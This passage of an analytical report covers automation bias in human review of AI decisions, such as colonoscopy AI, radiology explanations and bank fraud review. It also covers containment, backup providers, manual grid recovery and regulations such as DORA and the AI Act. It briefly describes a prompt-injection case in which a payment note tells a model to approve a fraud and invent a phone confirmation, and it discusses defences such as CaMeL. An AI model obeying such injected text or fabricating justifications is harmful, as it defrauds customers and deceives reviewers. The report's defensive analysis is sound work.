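The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. In 44 trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their detection rate with it should have risen above 28.4%. Lower rates both with and without AI fit better with a change that affected all examinations, such as a different workload or mix of patients. They could also mean that AI made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost.

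Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, their detection rate may recover within days of the AI's removal, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining. Researchers could test which explanation is right by switching the AI off for a month and measuring how quickly detection recovered.

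Bainbridge's concern about later generations, who never learn the work by hand, is harder to test because the effect takes years to appear. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent research on office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. A reviewer who feels this way is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

Less experienced staff may also gain the most from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. Dratsch's experiment suggests that less experienced staff would also be the worst at noticing when the AI was wrong. An organisation could reasonably decide to replace expensive specialists with juniors using AI, and might get good results for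 years, but it would lose the people most likely to notice the AI's errors.

### When the reviewer's data come from the attacked system

Even skilled, suspicious operators with plenty of time could have missed the Stuxnet attack, because their screens showed recorded readings instead of live ones. Operators can't verify an attacked system by relying on that system's own data.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. A normal reading should change an operator's estimate of the odds of an attack by

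P(normal reading during an attack) / P(normal reading without an attack)

If the attacker always replays normal readings, both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1, so watching the screen for another hour leaves the operator as uncertain as before. Even a fairly crude instrument is valuable if the attacker cannot alter it. Suppose the plant also has a vibration meter, out of the attacker's reach, that reads normal on 99% of ordinary days but only 10% of days with an attack. A normal reading from this meter cuts the odds of an attack to about a tenth, and an abnormal one multiplies them by 90.

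An analyst at the hypothetical bank has the same problem as the plant operator. The customer's usual device, the payee's history and the AI's score may all come from connected databases. If a thief has altered the payee's record, a fraudulent payment will look ordinary. Phoning the customer helps only if the number comes from a record the thief could not change.

Independent evidence takes time to collect. If each call takes three minutes, calling customers about all 10,000 of a day's decisions would take 500 hours. The bank could spare five hours a day, which is enough for 100 calls. It would have to choose which customers to call, preferably without relying entirely on the model it is checking.

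### When the AI also writes the explanation

A language model can give reasons for each decision, which gives reviewers more information, but those reasons come from the system under review. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it in other cases.

The form of the explanation matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms:

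| What GPT-4 provided | Accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points higher (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with short reasons | 2.5 points higher (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning seems the best format, but part of its advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned this way, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the ranked list. The advantage over the other formats remained when the researchers adjusted for correctness, but it was not significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

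More important for security, whether the explanation was correct had little effect on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis. They were evidently not using the explanation to check the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes earlier work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

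In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations, which refer to something outside the model, are safer to rely on. They studied 46 physicians using CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

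In 48 cases a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with two of the 25 where none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have judged the sources more generously. Still, a citation that looks relevant can evidently make a wrong answer more convincing.

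Chanda and colleagues' published counts also imply that CORA alone was correct about 87% of the time. The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but they would have done better still by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro's analyses show the same pattern.

An attacker who can influence a model's decision may also be able to influence its explanation. A fraudster who hides instructions in a payment note could ask the model to approve the payment and to write that staff confirmed the payee by phone on Tuesday. That reason is specific and convincing, but an analyst can check it if the bank keeps its call records in a system the model cannot write to. An explanation is most useful to a reviewer who treats it as a list of claims to verify elsewhere.

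### Designs that improve checking

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This does not fully prevent it, because all the physicians who used CORA had answered first and some still abandoned correct answers. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

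Having analysts decide before they see the AI's decision uses up much of the time automation was meant to save. If an analyst needs two minutes to reach an independent decision and 30 seconds to compare it with the AI's, checking 10,000 decisions a day takes about 417 hours, the work of 52 full-time analysts. Limiting the method to 500 important decisions reduces this to about 21 hours a day. The method also gives the organisation a record of every disagreement between analyst and AI, which ordinary approval does not produce. A sudden rise in disagreements could be an early sign that someone has tampered with the model.

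Another design gives the reviewer a second machine opinion. Trusting a single recommendation was the problem in the 2025 trial in Pakistan. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy with 72 physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT, whose advice again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on assessments by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

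The trial does not show how much of this gain came from the traffic light and how much from the general accuracy figure. The light takes reviewers little time to use, which makes it attractive for large volumes of decisions. But it helps only when the other models do not make the same mistake. An attack that caused the same error in all the models would produce a green light beside a wrong decision, and the reviewer would probably trust that decision more than without the light.

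Managers can also change the instructions. *Check the box!* reports on flight-simulator studies in which automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system also did better. But two-person crews were as prone to the bias as individuals. Adding a second analyst at the same screen would raise daily analyst time from 83 hours to 167, and this evidence gives little reason to expect a benefit.

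People and AI can also do different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this division was associated with better joint results, but they call the finding exploratory because the experiments also differed in other ways. At the bank, software could compare each payment with the customer's past behaviour while an analyst telephoned to check whether the payee was genuine. The analyst would then add information the software lacked instead of redoing the software's work in 30 seconds.

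Better checking can take longer even without a special procedure. In another trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. The extra time may be acceptable for a hospital patient, but a bank that has promised instant payments would have to break that promise to some customers if it took longer to check their payments.

### A field study with planted attacks

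These experiments don't show whether reviewers at work would catch deliberate manipulation. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 events in 100, the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, and the trials with ChatGPT put errors into three of six cases. A reviewer at work may see one error in 100 decisions and one attack in several years. Since people catch fewer errors when a machine is usually right, reviewers at work may catch fewer than the experiments suggest.

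A better test would plant false decisions in the ordinary work of a bank. The bank's management would authorise security specialists to add three a day to the 10,000 that reviewers see, and a separate control would stop the planted payments from leaving the bank. The reviewers would know that a study was under way but not when it started or which cases were false. Each day's three cases would be:

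- a copy of an ordinary error that the system had made in the past
- a manipulated decision with a persuasive explanation from the AI
- a manipulated decision with a persuasive explanation and matching false records on the reviewer's screen

Comparing how often reviewers caught each kind of error would show how much less protection they provide when an error is deliberate, and how much less again when the attacker also controls the information reviewers see. The specialists should be free to change their methods after failures, as real attackers would. They could also let a new type of payment run correctly for weeks before abusing it, much as Dratsch established trust with ten correct suggestions.

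The study would not have to be very large. If reviewers caught 50% of ordinary errors and 30% of manipulated decisions, about 93 cases of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one case of each kind per working day, that would take between four and five months. It would take longer if a few reviewers handled most of the cases, because the results would reflect those individuals more than reviewers in general.

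The bank could also randomly give half its reviewers an independent source of information, such as payee records that the main system cannot alter. If these reviewers caught many more of the cases with false records than the others did, the main obstacle would be a lack of independent information. If they did no better, the bank could repeat the test with twice as long for each decision, and then with staff who regularly practise without AI. It would also need to count the legitimate payments that reviewers rejected, since a reviewer who rejected every payment would catch every attack.

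A bank has little reason to publish a low catch rate, because doing so would embarrass it and encourage thieves. A regulator could collect results from several banks and publish only the totals. It would have to report results for manipulated cases separately, because they make up about two in 10,000 decisions, and overall accuracy would barely fall if reviewers missed them all.

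## Which remedies reduce the exposure and what they cost

If a field study showed that a bank's reviewers miss most manipulated payments, the bank could train them better or change its systems so that each missed payment does less harm. The second approach assumes that some failures will get through, so it appeals most to people who think large failures are inevitable. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) builds on Perrow to argue that countries and firms that cope well with recurring AI accidents could overtake those that won the race to develop AI. Jackson's four scenarios illustrate this argument but don't test it.

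### Dividing a service into zones

Containment keeps a fault or an intruder in one part of a system from reaching the rest. Microsoft already used it in the gateway that failed on 12 November 2026. The company calls the barriers between the gateway's partitions bulkheads, after the walls that stop one flooded compartment from sinking a ship, according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to shrink its failure zones, partition the gateway's capacity, and change how it distributes traffic and how Teams responds to a failure.

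The bulkheads that failed had the same purpose as these changes, so Windows Central is too confident in expecting the changes to prevent similar outages. Bulkheads are also partly software, and Perrow would expect them to have faults of their own. The best way to find out whether they work is to disable part of the service deliberately. Netflix has done this for years with its own servers, and has practised moving a whole region's traffic elsewhere.

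Zones need more spare capacity than a single pool. Take the earlier example of 100 servers that can each carry 1.25 units of traffic and together have to carry 110. A single pool can lose any 12 servers, but if the owner splits it into ten separate zones, each zone can lose only one of its ten. When servers fail at random, the results are:

| Servers lost | Customers without service, one pool | Customers without service, ten zones |
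|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | About 34% |
| 14 | All | About 42% |

Adding two servers to each zone, a 20% increase in total, would cut the 42% to about 7% if the same share of servers failed. Adding those 20 servers to the single pool instead would prevent its collapse. Pooling is therefore the better use of money for foreseeable loads, but zones are more useful against unexpected faults. If a hidden defect meant that each server could carry only 1.0, the enlarged pool would still collapse, while the enlarged zones would keep almost half of the customers connected.

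### Limiting what an AI agent can reach

Containment for an AI agent means restricting its permissions. In October 2025, Meta proposed that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. The hypothetical bank's complaints agent has all three. The bank could take away the agent's ability to send email, but an employee would then have to send every reply.

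In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed a less restrictive method called CaMeL. One model plans the task using only the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. Conventional software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks it from going anywhere the owner's rules forbid. On a standard set of office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

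CaMeL controls where information can go, but it doesn't ensure that the model interprets it correctly. A fraudster could still write a complaint that the model wrongly marks as urgent. Somebody also has to write the rules and approve exceptions, and an employee who approves exceptions all day is likely to stop reading them.

Many organisations may not have taken even simpler precautions. In *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover*, Mukkamala writes that his security company scanned 2,518 servers that connect AI agents to other systems and judged nearly one in four to be at critical risk. The company benefits from such warnings, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

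### Adding a second provider or model

Geer and colleagues' argument about monoculture leads to a different remedy, keeping an alternative that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. This helped several organisations during the Microsoft outage. According to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*, Air India rerouted its email and kept receiving customers' messages, and a large brokerage had a backup for Outlook, though it found client calls on Teams harder to manage.

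The alternative has to be large enough to take over the work. Microsoft had a second gateway, but said Exchange Online could not switch away from the first "for scale reasons", as ABP Live reports. If n providers share the work equally and the others must cover for any one that fails, together they need n/(n − 1) times the normal capacity, which is twice as much with two providers and one and a half times as much with three. Because two AI models may respond differently to the same instructions, customers also have to test their instructions on each model and repeat the tests whenever a provider updates its model.

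A second AI provider can be useless as a backup if both providers rely on a hidden shared supplier. IBTimes UK reports that on 12 November OpenAI's and Anthropic's connectors to Microsoft 365 both returned errors. Because each connector needed Microsoft, a company that paid for both so that its agent could always read its email might have lost both at once, and a second email system would have helped it more than a second AI model.

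Suppose two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If 0.2 percentage points of each provider's downtime come from a supplier they share, both are down at once for about 18 hours a year. Each provider is unavailable 1% of the time in either case, so a customer cannot detect the shared supplier by comparing reliability figures. The customer has to ask each provider which suppliers it uses, and those suppliers may have suppliers in common too.

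Customers can also create a shared weakness by choosing the same backup. Suppose one provider serves half the market and a second serves 30%. If the first fails and all its customers switch to the second, the second's load rises to 80% of the market, or about 2.7 times normal. It would probably fail too, much as Microsoft's remaining servers did. Customers have few alternatives to choose from. Mukkamala writes that the three largest cloud providers received about 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. He also cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 88% of companies' use of language models through developers' online services.

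### Restoring power by hand

The best-known case of a manual fallback defeating a cyberattack is from Ukraine, where attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors on 23 December 2015. They had broken in months earlier through emails with infected attachments and stolen the passwords that staff used for remote access. That day, they used the distributors' own control systems to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls. AI had no known part in the attack or the recovery.

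The distributors sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Repairing the control systems took far longer, and months later they were still working without some of their normal automation.

More automated utilities might find this harder. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that many American grid control systems had no manual backup. In 2019 Congress authorised a two-year pilot to study, among other things, whether simpler non-digital controls could protect the grid, and its sponsors cited the Ukrainian recovery. The Ukrainian crews also had an easier task because the attack hit local distribution while the national transmission grid kept running, so they only had to reconnect customers to it. After an attack on the transmission grid, operators would also have to match supply and demand, possibly without the forecasts they normally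 use.

Travel also takes time. If each substation visit takes an hour, ten crews can visit 30 substations in three hours. A utility with 600 substations and 20 crews would need 30 hours to visit them all, even if the crews worked without rest.

Utilities rehearse for such attacks. NERC has run an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011, in which utilities and government agencies respond to simulated attacks without touching the live grid. In November 2018 the American defence research agency DARPA held a physical test on Plum Island, New York, where engineers tried to restart an isolated grid while another team attacked it. Neither exercise appears to have produced a public estimate of how long a heavily automated distributor would take to restore power by hand, and there appears to be no published drill in which a utility that depends on AI operated without it.

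The cost depends on whether the utility employs the extra crews full-time or keeps them in reserve. To visit the 600 substations in six hours instead of 30, it would need 80 more crews of two people each. Employing those 160 people at $120,000 each would cost about $19 million a year. If the utility has a million customers and reconnects them at a steady rate, the average outage would fall from 15 hours to three. If an hour of power is worth $10 to each customer, that would save $120 million per attack. Full-time crews would therefore pay for themselves only if the chance of such an attack was above 16% a year, unless they were also useful after storms. Training 160 reservists for ten days a year at $500 a day would cost $0.8 million, which would be worthwhile if the chance was above about 0.7% a year. This supports the kind of reserve RAND proposes, provided that ten days a year is enough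 practice.

Even a simple fallback can fail because of a dependence nobody noticed. Outlook India reported that during the Microsoft outage, a sheriff's office in Colorado had to ask people to post bond in person because its online payments relied on email notifications from Outlook. Where staff could use telephones and paper, they got through much less work than usual. Pharmacies in Britain warned of prescription delays, and a judge in Manchester sent jurors home.

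A fallback does not address data theft, and attackers may want to trigger it. If the hypothetical bank lets small payments through unscored whenever its fraud model is down, a thief who disables the model can make small payments without fraud checks until it is restored. Researchers who distrust human checking add that a manual fallback works only as well as staff have practised it.

### What financial regulators require

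The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes parts of these remedies compulsory for financial firms, which must test their systems and plan how they would leave a supplier. Europe's three financial supervisory authorities use the firms' supplier registers to find providers that many firms depend on and would struggle to replace, as Libnanews' *Banks* (2026) explains. The authorities' first list, in November 2025, named 19 critical providers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer.

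The authorities can inspect these providers, demand information and make recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2026). They can penalize a provider for refusing to cooperate with an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. If a provider rejects one, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. That threat is hard to believe when hundreds of banks rely on the same cloud company, because carrying it out could cause the disruption that DORA exists to prevent.

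DORA has produced useful data. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with failures at outside providers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). Only about 10% were cybersecurity incidents. The 29% is about 980 reports but probably far fewer separate provider failures, because one failure can prompt many firms to report. The figures may also include too many minor events. France's banking federation says 30 to 40% of reported incidents should not have needed reporting, according to Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA* (2026).

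Oversight is expensive for the providers too. The telecommunications company Orange, one of the 19, has been under audit for a year and does not expect the result before February 2027. It set up a dedicated team and hired outside lawyers. The audit has led Orange to reduce about 30 points of concern to nine, but Alliancy gives no evidence that Orange's services fail less often.

Some firms have not yet taken basic precautions. Malta's financial regulator found that some were not testing all their important systems at least once a year, and that some had no formal contract with a supplier, according to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026). The European Central Bank plans a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud companies as part of its supervision for 2027 to 2029.

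Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. The first four designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. In November the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). British regulators can go further than European ones by making binding rules for a particular supplier, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

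Microsoft had been under this regime for four months when its gateway failed. The failure is weak evidence of whether the regime works, because oversight had barely begun and covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, which may not include email.

These rules are closest to the view that favours shared platforms, because they leave the large providers in place and are meant to make them more reliable. Inspecting nine companies is much easier than inspecting every bank that uses them. Critics could argue, much as Green does about human oversight, that official supervision may make firms too comfortable depending on one supplier. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) addresses this concern by emphasising that firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for their failure.

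AI developers are mostly outside both regimes. A parliamentary committee said that Britain may need to designate specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). In July 2026 the European authorities set out how financial firms should manage risks from the most advanced AI models. Their statement places no new legal duties on the developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026), but customers will probably ask for stricter contract terms.

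### Rules on human control

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. High-risk systems include those that help keep electricity, gas or water supplies safe. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

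The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, though Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness is not enough. The Act exempts fraud detection from the high-risk category for credit scoring, and one of its recitals (explanatory notes to the law) excludes software used only for cybersecurity from the category for infrastructure. Article 14 would therefore probably not apply to the hypothetical bank's fraud model. The exemptions do help defenders by leaving them free to automate responses that have to be fast.

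The United States relies more on advice. In December 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with Australia's cyber agency and other partners, published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The principles advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, maintain the skills needed to work without AI, and ensure the system can fail safely. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

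One of its technical suggestions is to send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. An attacker who takes over the model can still mislead operators but cannot operate a breaker through that connection. This is slower because a person has to carry out the model's advice.

ARI argues that existing American rules and policies do not manage the risks of the AI sector as a whole. It wants the government to designate the sector as critical infrastructure, mainly because it expects this to improve coordination. Better coordination could help companies share warnings, but designation alone would not require a provider to build smaller zones or a bank to keep a fallback.

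Pendleton and colleagues think today's choices will soon be costly to reverse. Their December 2026 recommendations are for federal and state governments, companies and other organisations, and draw on practices that made earlier technologies safer to adopt. They also argue that the AI boom is strong enough to pay for resilience. The arithmetic supports this, since 1% of a $300 billion investment would pay for $3 billion of testing and spare capacity. But customers and the public bear many of the losses from a failure, so a provider that compares only its own costs and benefits will spend too little. A company may also prefer to wait until it knows which precautions work, although waiting costs more if the system is much harder to redesign later.

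### Where the remedies conflict

A second provider protects against outages but gives attackers another way in. If each provider has an independent 2% annual chance of a breach that exposes a customer's data, using both raises the customer's risk to about 4%. That may be acceptable for an emergency telephone service, which mainly needs to stay available, but not for an archive of medical records. A customer could withhold its data from the second provider until the first fails, but then the second could not take over immediately.

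Human approval can make defence too slow. Suppose an infection starts on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every five minutes. Software that disconnects the first computer within ten seconds stops the infection there. If an analyst takes 30 minutes to approve the same step, 64 computers will be infected by then. But an attacker could fake signs of infection so that the software disconnects healthy machines. A company could let its software disconnect up to 50 office computers without approval, and require approval to disconnect more than that or any machine that controls physical equipment. This would limit the damage from both false alarms and slow approval.

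Staged updates prolong exposure to known flaws. If a provider has patched 1% of its servers at first, 10% after a day, 50% after two days and all of them after three, each server waits an average of 2.4 days. Every server is patched in time if attackers need five days to build an attack, but if they need only one, servers are exposed for an average of 1.4 days.

Much shorter stages would still catch some bad updates. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers almost as soon as they received it, so a trial on 1% of them for an hour might have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft installed its July fix gradually, but the defect took months to appear. Limiting that kind of failure therefore depends on the zones and fallbacks already in place.
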